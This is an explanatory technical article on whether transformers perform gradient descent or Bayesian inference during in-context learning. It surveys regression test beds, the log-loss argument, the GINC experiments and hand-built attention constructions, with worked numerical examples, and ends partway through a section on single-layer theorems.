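# Claims that transformers run gradient descent or Bayesian inference in context

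## In-context learning and what it means to implement an algorithm

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a task from examples in its input, while its weights stay the same. The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this ability with a short prompt: "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A language model continues with "dog". The prompt doesn't mention French or translation, and the same network would perform a different task if given a different list of pairs.

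Here, in-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues on the language model GPT-3. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for any prediction that improves as a prompt gets longer.

Since the weights do not change, whatever adapts to the examples must be in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between prompt and answer. Researchers disagree about what procedure the network carries out when it computes them. Some describe it as Bayesian inference, following *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) by Xie and colleagues. Others, following von Oswald and colleagues, describe it as gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, run within a single pass through the network.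 Still others propose mechanisms that fit neither description. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a transformer computes and agreeing on what it means for a network to "do" an algorithm.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors. In a language model, each vector initially encodes a token (a word or piece of a word); in the experiments below, it encodes a number or a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Later layers can use what earlier layers added, so a deep network can carry out a computation in stages. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats depth as a kind of computation time.

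Attention moves information between positions. From the vector at position i, an attention layer computes three new vectors by matrix multiplication: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The dot product q_i·k_j scores how well position j matches position i. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √m) / Σ_r exp(q_i·k_r / √m)

Here m is the dimension of the key vectors. The output at position i is the weighted sum of values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. These sums include only positions up to i, because a network learning to predict the next item must not have access to it. The last position, where the network produces its answer, can therefore draw on every example in the prompt. Each layer runs several such attention heads in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

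Much of the theory studies linear attention, which drops the softmax and weights each value by the plain dot product, giving Σ_j (q_i·k_j) v_j. This makes the algebra far easier, but a theorem about linear attention does not automatically hold for the softmax attention that language models normally use.

### Linear regression as a test bed

Ordinary text makes it hard to tell whether a model is running a learning algorithm. Nobody can write down the best possible continuation of a prompt, and a model that translates "chien" may have learned to translate during training and used the examples only to recognise the task. Garg and colleagues avoided both problems by using prompts made of function inputs and outputs instead of words.

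Their simplest case is the linear function y = w·x, where x is a list of d = 20 numbers and w is a hidden list of 20 weights. For every prompt they draw a new w and new inputs from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), compute the outputs, and lay the pairs out in a row:

x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x_query

The network has to output w·x_query without receiving w. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on this task from scratch, using no text. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step, so it covered 32 million different functions. The training loss was the squared error after one example, after two, and so on through the prompt. They then froze the weights and tested the network on new functions.

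The trained network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares, the textbook method, reaches exactly zero error after 20 examples, because 20 noiseless equations determine 20 unknowns.

Garg and colleagues tested whether the network could have stored the functions it met in training and picked the closest one. Even the best of the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the original, although the best vector in its training set would have left an error of about 0.5. These results are good evidence that the network doesn't look up a stored function, but they don't show which procedure it does use.

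The set-up is useful because the optimal answer is known. For each prompt, a researcher can compare the network's prediction with the output of the best possible method or any rival. The comparison is most revealing with fewer than 20 examples, where many different w fit the data perfectly and each method must select one. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, called linear regression "an ideal test-bed" because it is thoroughly understood and has many algorithmic solutions. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with the first formal treatment of the ability. Researchers have continued to use linear regression, and *Context Collapse* (2026) uses it as a "controlled and analytically tractable setting".

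Garg and colleagues also successfully trained transformers to learn sparse linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks in context. They left open how far language models do anything comparable.

### The candidate algorithms

In what follows, X is the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, y is the list of their outputs, n is the number of examples, and D is the full set of examples. Each of the main candidate algorithms can be written in one line with this notation.

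- Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most reduces the squared error, with step size η: w ← w − (η/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y).
- Least squares goes straight to the minimum, ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and takes the smallest weights when several fits tie.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on large weights: ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.
- Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(w), the probability of each w before any examples arrive. In the test bed this is w ~ N(0, I).
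- The posterior is the prior after the examples have reweighted it: p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).
- The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions of all possible w, each with its posterior weight: p(y | x_query, D) = ∫ p(y | x_query, w) p(w | D) dw.

These procedures can make the same predictions. Suppose the prior on w is Gaussian with variance τ² and the outputs have Gaussian noise with variance σ². The mean of the posterior predictive distribution then equals the ridge prediction with λ = σ²/τ², a standard result that Akyürek and colleagues rely on. As the noise goes to zero, the ridge solution approaches the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. Gradient descent from w = 0 converges to the same solution if the step size is small enough. So on the noiseless task of Garg and colleagues, ideal Bayesian inference, least squares and a long run of gradient descent all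 give the same prediction.

Gradient descent gives a different estimate from the other methods only when it stops early. One step from zero gives the estimate (η/n) Σ y_i x_i, a scaled average of outputs times inputs. Garg and colleagues included this average, with η = 1, among their baselines. It did far worse than their 12-layer transformer, so the transformer's answers are not those of that single step.

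The claim that a transformer does Bayesian inference also yields no predictions until the prior is specified. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a "memorizing" predictor, whose prior covers only the finite list of tasks in the training data, from a "generalizing" one, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. Both follow Bayes' rule exactly, but they can give very different answers on a task that was not on the list.

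### Could compute, matches, runs

Imagine two pocket calculators that both return 1,081 for 23 × 47. Calculator A uses the long multiplication taught in schools: 23 × 7 = 161, 23 × 40 = 920, and the sum of the two. Calculator B keeps doubling 47, which gives 47, 94, 188, 376 and 752, and then adds the entries for 1, 2, 4 and 16, because those make 23. Now somebody remarks that calculator B "does long multiplication". The remark could mean any of three things:

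1. An engineer could program B's chip to do long multiplication. This is true, and irrelevant to the program now on the chip.
2. B gives the same answers as long multiplication. This is true as well, for all numbers that fit on the display.
3. B gets its answers by long multiplication. This is false. The number 161 never comes up.

The sentence "transformers do gradient descent in context" has the same three readings, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

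One can prove that a transformer could compute an algorithm, usually with a construction, a set of weights chosen by hand that makes the network carry out the steps. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, prove that a fixed number of layers, with vectors whose size grows in proportion to d, is enough for one step of gradient descent on one example. They add that such proofs bound what a transformer needs to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Zhao makes the same distinction about the broader theorems on which functions transformers can approximate, noting that suitable weights exist but training may never find them.

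The claim that a trained model matches an algorithm means that the two are functionally equivalent, giving the same outputs for the same inputs over a stated range. Akyürek and colleagues measure this as the average squared difference between two predictors' outputs on randomly drawn prompts. Agreement on Gaussian inputs with 20 dimensions doesn't establish agreement on other inputs, which has to be measured separately.

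The claim that the model runs the algorithm is mechanistic. It means that the model's internal steps correspond to the algorithm's steps and produce the output. Finding the intermediate value 161 in a calculator's memory would be suggestive, but changing it to 171 and seeing the answer rise by ten would be much better evidence. Experiments on transformers follow the same logic, using probes to read a quantity from the activations and interventions to change it. A network that runs gradient descent can compute it and will give its answers, but neither property is enough to show that a network runs gradient descent.

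The claim that a transformer runs gradient descent in context can also be confused with the fact that gradient descent trained it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a philosophical paper on explaining AI systems, warns against confusing the program a network executes with the learning algorithm that developed it. In the test bed, training adjusted 9.5 million weights over half a million steps and then stopped. The in-context claim is about an estimate of the 20 numbers in w, which would have to exist in the activations and improve from layer to layer within one pass. A network that worked this way would be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimisation process.

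### Which transformers

A claim can also be true of one kind of transformer and false of another. Garg and colleagues used a task-trained transformer, which they trained only on sequences of example pairs in the same format as the test. A pretrained language model is trained to predict the next token of general text, and it develops in-context learning even though that was not the goal of training. Most of the regression evidence concerns task-trained transformers. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues mark four of the five studies listed under regression as using specially designed models.

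Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguish two hypotheses in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The strong hypothesis is that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent for any weights produced by pretraining and any well-defined task. The weak hypothesis is that, for a given task, there are some weights, trained or hand-built, for which the equivalence holds. They argue that evidence for the weak hypothesis does little to support the strong one, because a task-trained model practises the same tasks it is tested on and can rely on a constant format of input-output pairs followed by a query.

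The warning is fair, but there are reasonable positions between the two hypotheses. One could reasonably hold that certain language models run something like gradient descent on certain tasks, which is a much stronger claim than "some weights exist" and a much weaker one than "any model, any task". The weak hypothesis also groups hand-built weights with trained ones, although finding a trained network that matches gradient descent is more interesting than proving that one could be built. Shen and colleagues also define "algorithmic equivalence" by equal outputs, which this report calls functional equivalence.

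### Marr's levels

Several of the original papers frame this using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. Marr's example is a cash register. The computational level covers what the device computes and why. A cash register does addition because the rules of fair billing (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, which involves a representation for the numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The third level is the physical machinery. The levels constrain each other only loosely, and Marr stresses that several algorithms can often carry out the same computation.

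Akyürek and colleagues assign their output comparisons to the computational level and their search for intermediate quantities to the algorithmic level. The division is sensible, but they loosely describe the computational-level work as identifying "the *kind of algorithms*" that in-context learning implements. In Marr's scheme, a match in outputs identifies the function but not which algorithm computes it.

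The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts need not compete, because they can describe different levels. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, use Bayesian models at the computational level to describe the ideal solution, and consider them useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference. Wurgaft and colleagues take a similar approach. Their Bayesian model predicts a transformer's outputs almost perfectly throughout training, but because it doesn't use the transformer's weights, it leaves the mechanism undetermined. "Runs gradient descent", taken at face value, is a claim about the algorithmic level. A network could reach the Bayesian answer by gradient steps, and then both descriptions would be true. They conflict only if the Bayesian claim is also about the mechanism, for example, that the network keeps a list of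 hypotheses in its activations and reweights them as examples come in.

Describing a network's arithmetic is not enough to settle which algorithm it implements. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that one can always call the forward pass the algorithm and the vectors its representations, but that this answer is trivial without some interpretation of what the vectors represent. Behaviour can still help distinguish between algorithms. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information, and he credited experiments on human perception with showing that the brain does not use his first algorithm for stereo vision.

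## The case for Bayesian inference

The Bayesian account starts from the training objective, which for networks that predict sequences is usually to minimise log loss. If the training sequences come from many different sources, the predictor with the lowest possible log loss is a Bayesian one. The proof takes a few lines and does not depend on the network's architecture or internal workings.

### The log-loss argument

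Suppose that each training sequence arises in two stages. A random draw picks a source θ with probability P(θ), and that source generates a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). A source could be a coin with a certain bias or, for text, a kind of document. The network receives x but not θ, so its training data follow the mixture

P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

Let q(x_t | x_<t) be the probability a predictor gives to the item at position t after the earlier items. Its log loss there is −log q(x_t | x_<t), which is small if the predictor gave a high probability to what actually came next. Over a whole sequence the losses add up to −log q(x), and their expected value is

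E[−log q(x)] = −Σ_x P(x) log q(x) = H(P) + KL(P‖q)

The entropy H(P) does not depend on the predictor. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(P‖q) measures how far q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q and P are equal, so the best predictor is q = P. Dividing P(x_≤t) by P(x_<t) and applying Bayes' rule gives its prediction for the next item:

P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(θ | x_<t) P(x_t | θ, x_<t)

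This is the posterior predictive distribution again, with sources in place of weight vectors. The prior is how often each source occurs in training.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument for memory-based networks trained on many tasks. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, proved a version for sets of input-output examples. They showed that the training loss equals the expected KL divergence between the exact posterior predictive distribution and the network's prediction, plus a constant. If some setting of the weights produces the exact distribution, any setting that minimizes the loss does too.

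The argument describes the minimum of the loss, which a real network may not reach. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser, since this depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the memory available. Also, because the loss is an average over the training distribution, a network can be badly wrong about sequences that almost never occur in training while its loss increases very little.

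### Two coins and a counter

Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. Somebody picks one with equal chances and flips it twice, getting heads both times. The likelihood is 0.8² = 0.64 for the first coin and 0.2² = 0.04 for the second, so the posterior probability that the first coin was picked is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.941. The probability of heads on the next flip is therefore 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765.

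A much simpler device gives the same answers. It stores one whole number, d, which is the number of heads so far minus the number of tails, and it looks up its prediction in a table:

| d (heads minus tails) | Posterior for the 0.8 coin | Prediction for heads |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.791 |

The device needs only the left and right columns, because each head multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each tail divides them by 4. The posterior log-odds are therefore always d · ln 4, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, regardless of the order of the flips.

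The counter's outputs are exactly Bayesian. Arguably, d is even the posterior, expressed in units of ln 4. But the counter doesn't multiply likelihoods, store a probability for either coin or average two predictions. Whoever wrote the table did all of that beforehand. In a trained network, training would have done it, so Ortega and colleagues describe the Bayesian update as amortized, or pre-computed. They write that such networks behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

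Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM on ten-flip sequences from coins of unknown bias, and it learned something close to a counter. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. With a uniform prior on the bias, the ideal prediction for heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), which depends only on the two counts. When the researchers plotted the LSTM's memory states along their two main directions of variation, the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. They note that training does not force the network to find the smallest sufficient memory, and that different random starting weights can produce different internal mechanisms.

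Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a two-layer transformer on flips of coins with biases of only 0.2 or 0.8. They trained a second copy on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tested both on the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. Exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors differ by 2.290 bits. The two differences agree within the measurement error of 0.015 bits, which is strong evidence that the transformers' predictions reflect the prior in their training data.

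### Networks trained on a chosen prior

Müller and colleagues turned the log-loss argument into a practical method. They choose a prior over functions, sample many artificial datasets from it, hide some of the labels and train a transformer to predict them. The trained network then takes a new dataset and outputs a distribution over the label of a new point in a single pass. They call these models prior-data fitted networks, which are task-trained transformers in the terms used here.

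Their clearest test uses Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which statisticians can compute the posterior predictive distribution exactly. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match held for datasets of up to 2,000 examples and improved as the network trained on more artificial datasets.

Müller and colleagues then made the smoothness and scale of the functions unknown too, which rules out an exact formula. The network had a lower log loss than two standard approximations and made its predictions more than 200 times faster than the quicker of the two. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), researchers have since applied such networks to tabular data, causal inference and Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which experiment to run next.

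Statisticians usually approximate the posterior over functions and then derive predictions from it. Müller and colleagues train the network on the predictions directly, without constructing the posterior. Their results are therefore excellent evidence of functional equivalence, at least for data that resemble samples from the prior, but they don't show how the network computes its predictions.

### From documents to prompts

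Language models are pretrained on ordinary documents, which look quite different from a prompt made of separate examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, which Zhou and colleagues credit as the first Bayesian reading of in-context learning, addresses this mismatch.

Xie and colleagues model a document as the output of a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The probability of each move depends only on the current state and on a latent concept θ, which is drawn from a prior p(θ) once for each document. In biographies, for example, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. A good predictor of such documents has to infer the concept from the text so far, because the concept affects everything that follows.

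In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", all three lines fit the biography concept, and inferring that concept gives the answer "Polish". But a biography would hardly ever jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt as a whole is very improbable under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues ask whether the Bayesian predictor still infers the right concept.

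Call the concept behind the prompt θ*, and let the prompt contain n examples of k tokens each. With a finite set of concepts, the predictor's probability for an output y is

p(y | prompt) ∝ Σ_θ p(y | prompt, θ) · exp(n · r_n(θ)) · p(θ)

where r_n(θ) = (1/n) log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

The quantity r_n(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between a concept θ and the correct concept θ*. It is zero when θ = θ*, so the exponential factor for θ* stays at 1. If r_n(θ) approaches a negative constant for every rival concept, the rivals' factors shrink exponentially and eventually only θ* influences the prediction. In the coin example, if the 0.8 coin is in use, the average log-likelihood ratio for the 0.2 coin is −0.6 · ln 4, or about −0.83 per flip. After ten typical flips, the 0.2 coin's factor is about 0.0002.

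With prompts, the joins can spoil this. An improbable join might happen to be less improbable under a rival concept, and so count as evidence for it. Xie and colleagues bound the damage per example with two error terms. One, ε_start, covers examples that begin in unusual hidden states, and the other, ε_delim, covers the separator between examples. Their distinguishability condition requires the evidence inside each example to outweigh both, for every rival θ:

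Σ_{j=1..k} KL_j(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

KL_j is the expected divergence between the two concepts' predictions for the j-th token of an example. If the condition holds, the predictor's most probable output becomes the most probable output under the prompt's distribution as n grows. Its error rate therefore falls to the lowest any predictor could achieve.

Longer examples add terms to the left side and don't change the right side. More examples don't help satisfy the condition, because each one adds both evidence and error. When some rivals are too similar to θ* to satisfy it, Xie and colleagues prove under further assumptions that the excess error still shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions.

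The theorem also requires that the concept behind the prompt belong to the family in the training data, that the separator not strongly favour one concept, and that every move between hidden states be possible under θ*. The most important assumption is that the language model fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Given that assumption, the proof is only about the distribution p and does not involve the transformer.

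### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues built a small artificial language called GINC (Generative IN-Context learning dataset) to test whether trained networks behave like the ideal predictor. Each hidden state combines one of ten entities, such as a person, with one of ten properties, such as nationality, and the pair determines the token. A concept is a table of probabilities for moving from one property to the next. The training data contain five concepts and 1,000 documents, totaling about 10 million tokens.

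They trained transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers, along with an LSTM, and averaged the results over five training runs. The test prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score was possible. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, for the transformers and the LSTM alike. With 64 examples of length 10, the results for the smallest and largest vocabularies were:

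| Network | Parameters | Validation loss (50 tokens) | Prompt accuracy (50 tokens) | Prompt accuracy (150 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50 | 60.2% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33 | 81.2% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33 | 84.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35 | 95.8% | 99.2% |

The LSTM had the fewest parameters and did best. Xie and colleagues suggest this may be because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models. The result fits the log-loss argument, which applies to any architecture. Success on GINC also can't be evidence for a mechanism specific to attention, since an LSTM has no attention.

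The validation losses, which measure prediction on ordinary documents, show a weakness in the exact-fit assumption. The 12-layer transformer predicts documents slightly better than the LSTM but is almost 15 points worse on prompts. Prompts are so improbable under the training distribution that errors on them hardly affect the loss, so two networks that fit the documents about equally well can differ greatly in how closely they follow the Bayesian prediction on a prompt.

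Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy improves with scale even when the loss stays the same, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 12-layer and 16-layer transformers have equal losses, but the 95% intervals around their accuracies overlap, and the 12-layer model is slightly more accurate with the largest vocabulary.

Three further experiments with the 4-layer transformer changed the concepts:

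- After training on documents from a single concept, accuracy did not rise with more examples. A Bayesian predictor with one concept in its prior has no concept to infer.
- Training on random data containing every possible token transition also failed to produce in-context learning, so variety in the transitions is not enough by itself.
- The normally trained network failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from training. Bayes' rule leads to the same failure, because a hypothesis with prior probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

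The Bayesian account is consistent with both the failure on new concepts and the regression experiments of Garg and colleagues, whose transformer handled weight vectors absent from its training data. Garg and colleagues drew their weights from a continuous distribution that covers every possible vector, while the GINC prior covers only five tables.

Models trained on GINC also reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four examples and tried all 24 orders of each, and accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. In a variant of GINC with more predictable transitions, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompt structure is a distraction until there are enough examples, which is roughly consistent with their error terms. The order effect is harder to interpret because the ideal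 predictor for this language may also depend somewhat on order, since the examples are not independent under the training distribution. Xie and colleagues don't report how much the ideal predictor's accuracy would vary on the same prompts.

"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests one of its predictions on GPT-3, using a passage-completion task. The theory predicts that longer examples improve accuracy, because the extra tokens help to identify the concept. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy and five short ones 69.8%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the short examples to make the prompt longer gave 69.6%. The direction of the difference agrees with the theory, but a gap of 0.9 points is weak evidence.

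### What the account explains

The log-loss argument and the theorem of Xie and colleagues are both about outputs, which a counter or a very large lookup table could also produce. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe learning as a result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm". The word "implicit" in their title therefore refers to a match between the model's outputs and those of Bayesian inference.

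*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also notes that the log-loss results concern what training should produce, not what a finite transformer computes. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues have not proved that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. It adds that Bayesian predictions in context do not make gradient training a Bayesian update of the network's weights.

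Many researchers find the Bayesian account explanatory partly because it addresses why a network trained only to predict text should learn from examples at all. Wurgaft and colleagues place their Bayesian model in the tradition of rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best available solution to a problem under limited computing resources. In Marr's terms, this is an explanation at the computational level, so it can be correct without describing the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

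The Bayesian account also explains why a few examples can be enough. A Stanford AI Lab post based on the work of Xie and colleagues describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept that the model acquired in pretraining. Three lines giving the nationalities of Einstein, Gandhi and Curie can't teach a model the nationalities of other famous people, but they can indicate that the prompt is about nationality. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) calls this skill recognition and contrasts it with skill learning, which means learning a function that pretraining did not contain. Bayesian inference can also account for skill learning if the prior is broad enough to include the new function.

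The best argument for the account is that it can predict the size of a network's mistakes, which the vaguer claim that the network "learns from context" can't do. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences in which each token stands for a pair of symbols that evolve independently. They then scrambled the token labels, which destroyed the independence. A Bayesian predictor that still assumes the two symbols are independent can't fully adapt, however long the sequence. They calculated from the training distribution alone that it would keep losing 2.237 bits per token compared with a predictor that knows the true source. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits, and the exact Bayesian predictor's was 2.299 on the same sequences.

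Even so, Feder and Urbanke caution that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation". They hypothesize a mechanism similar to the coin counter, in which attention selects the relevant earlier positions and adds up counts, and the feed-forward layers turn the counts into a forecast. The prior would be built into that last step.

Predictions this precise require a known prior. If any prior is allowed, every next-token predictor is trivially Bayesian, because the prior can put all its weight on the distribution the predictor defines. Researchers specified the prior in the experiments with coins, Gaussian processes and GINC, but nobody can do that for the text that trains a language model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) nevertheless extends the Bayesian description to large language models, treating their outputs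 as inference over latent concepts. Another approach is to test properties that a whole class of Bayesian predictors must share whatever their prior. One is the martingale property, which requires that predictions not drift in a predictable direction as the model reads its own samples.

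## The case for gradient descent in small trained transformers

The gradient-descent account is a claim about how a network computes its outputs, while the Bayesian account describes the outputs themselves. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) worked out by hand a set of weights that would let one attention layer take a gradient step. They then trained small networks on regression problems and found almost the same weights in the simplest of them.

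### Changing the targets instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes a model's weights, but a transformer has no obvious place to keep those weights while it reads a prompt. An attention layer can only add to the vectors in its sequence, and those vectors hold examples. The construction therefore changes the examples instead of the weights.

Take the linear model w·x with the squared-error loss

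L(w) = (1/2n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i)²

One gradient step with step size η changes the weights by

Δw = −(η/n) Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_i

and the error on example i becomes

(w + Δw)·x_i − y_i = w·x_i − (y_i − Δw·x_i)

Updating only the weights (left side) gives the same errors as keeping the old weights and subtracting Δw·x_i from each target (right side). The gradient of a linear model depends only on the errors and the inputs, so the next step is also the same. A procedure that repeatedly subtracts Δw·x_i from the targets therefore does gradient descent on w without explicitly storing w.

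The same steps can also update the query. Its y-entry starts at −w₀·x_query, where w₀ is the starting weight vector, and each step subtracts Δw·x_query from it. The entry always equals minus the current prediction, so flipping its sign gives the answer. If w₀ is zero, the entry starts at 0.

### One attention layer that takes the step

Each example forms a single vector (x_i, y_i), and the query forms the vector (x_query, 0). Besides the matrices that produce keys, queries and values, an attention layer has a projection matrix P, which multiplies the weighted sum of values before the layer adds it to the residual stream. With semicolons separating the rows of each matrix, the construction is:

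- W_K = W_Q = [I, 0; 0, 0], which keeps the x-part of a vector and deletes the y-part.
- W_V = [0, 0; w₀ᵀ, −1], which turns (x_i, y_i) into (0, w₀·x_i − y_i), the starting model's error on example i.
- P = (η/n) I, which supplies the step size.

The score between example i and position j is then x_i·x_j. The layer leaves the x-part of position j unchanged and adds this to its y-entry:

(η/n) Σ_i (w₀·x_i − y_i)(x_i·x_j) = −Δw·x_j

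This is exactly the change the gradient step requires, and the layer makes it at every position at once. The sum covers only the examples, not the query.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is x = 3, the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.4.

| Example | Value (0 − y) | Score with the query (x · 3) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −2 | 3 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | −4 | 6 | −24 |

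The products sum to −30. Multiplying by η/n = 0.2 gives −6, so the query's y-entry goes from 0 to −6, and flipping the sign at readout gives 6. Ordinary gradient descent gives Δw = −0.2 × [(−2)(1) + (−4)(2)] = 2 and also predicts 2 × 3 = 6.

The layer also reduces both example targets to zero, because a step size of 0.4 happens to reach the minimum in one step. With a step size of 0.2, the first layer would leave targets of 1 and 2 and a query entry of −3. A second, identical layer would use those targets to add −1.5 to the query entry, bringing it to −4.5, which corresponds to a prediction of 4.5. Two ordinary gradient steps of the same size take the weight from 0 to 1 to 1.5, which also gives 4.5.

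Other weights produce the same output, because it depends only on the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and doubling the first while halving the second leaves it unchanged. The construction is much more compact than that of Akyürek and colleagues, which needs several layers for one step.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on noiseless linear regression with 10 inputs and 10 examples per prompt. They drew each task's hidden weights from a standard Gaussian and its inputs uniformly between −1 and 1, with new tasks at every training step. For comparison, they searched for the hand-built layer's best step size on 10,000 tasks, then ran both layers on 10,000 validation tasks.

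They compared the two layers' predictions and their sensitivities, meaning the derivative of each prediction with respect to the query input. Both layers' predictions are linear in the query, so the sensitivity is the weight vector that the layer has implicitly fitted to the examples. By the end of training, the cosine similarity between the two sensitivities was almost exactly 1 and the predictions were nearly identical.

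Von Oswald and colleagues note that two different algorithms could still produce such similar models, so they added three tests.

Averaging the trained and hand-built weights, after correcting for the arbitrary scaling between the two matrix products, gave a layer with the same loss as either original. Plots of the trained matrices also show the same diagonal pattern as the hand-built ones.

The trained layer's loss also followed that of gradient descent when inputs came from wider or narrower ranges than in training, and when the hidden weights used to generate the data were scaled up or down. The losses matched even where both did badly. A step size tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for bigger inputs, and both overshot in the same way.

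Finally, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. With full-size updates, both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. When the researchers multiplied every update by 0.75, both reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps, along the same curve.

The weight comparison is the most important of these results. Two layers with the same weights give the same output for every input, so the tests with shifted data and repeated updates mostly confirm the match in the weights. The match depended on enough variety in training. In separate runs on a fixed set of tasks, layers trained on very few tasks did not align with gradient descent, but alignment was almost perfect with more than about 2,000.

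### Theorems about a single layer

Experiments can't rule out that training missed a better layer. Three theoretical papers from 2023 address this possibility for one layer of linear attention, and each proves a different result.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, assume noiseless data, Gaussian inputs with any covariance, and hidden weights from a standard Gaussian. They prove that a layer taking one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero is a global minimiser of the training loss. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance λ_i, the best preconditioner multiplies the step by

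1 / [ ((n+1)/n) λ_i + (1/n) Σ_k λ_k ]

For two inputs with variances 1 and 0.25, the multipliers are 0.90 and 3.08 when the prompt has 20 examples. With unlimited examples they would be 1 and 4, which would cancel the difference in variance completely. The smaller multipliers make the layer take a smaller step when a short prompt gives only a noisy estimate.

If the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the multipliers are all equal, and the layer takes one plain gradient step with η = n/(n + d + 1). The expected error is then (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error from always answering zero. With 20 input dimensions and 20 examples, this fraction is 0.51, far above the 0.02 of Garg and colleagues' 12-layer transformer. These theorems therefore can't by themselves explain what the larger network does.

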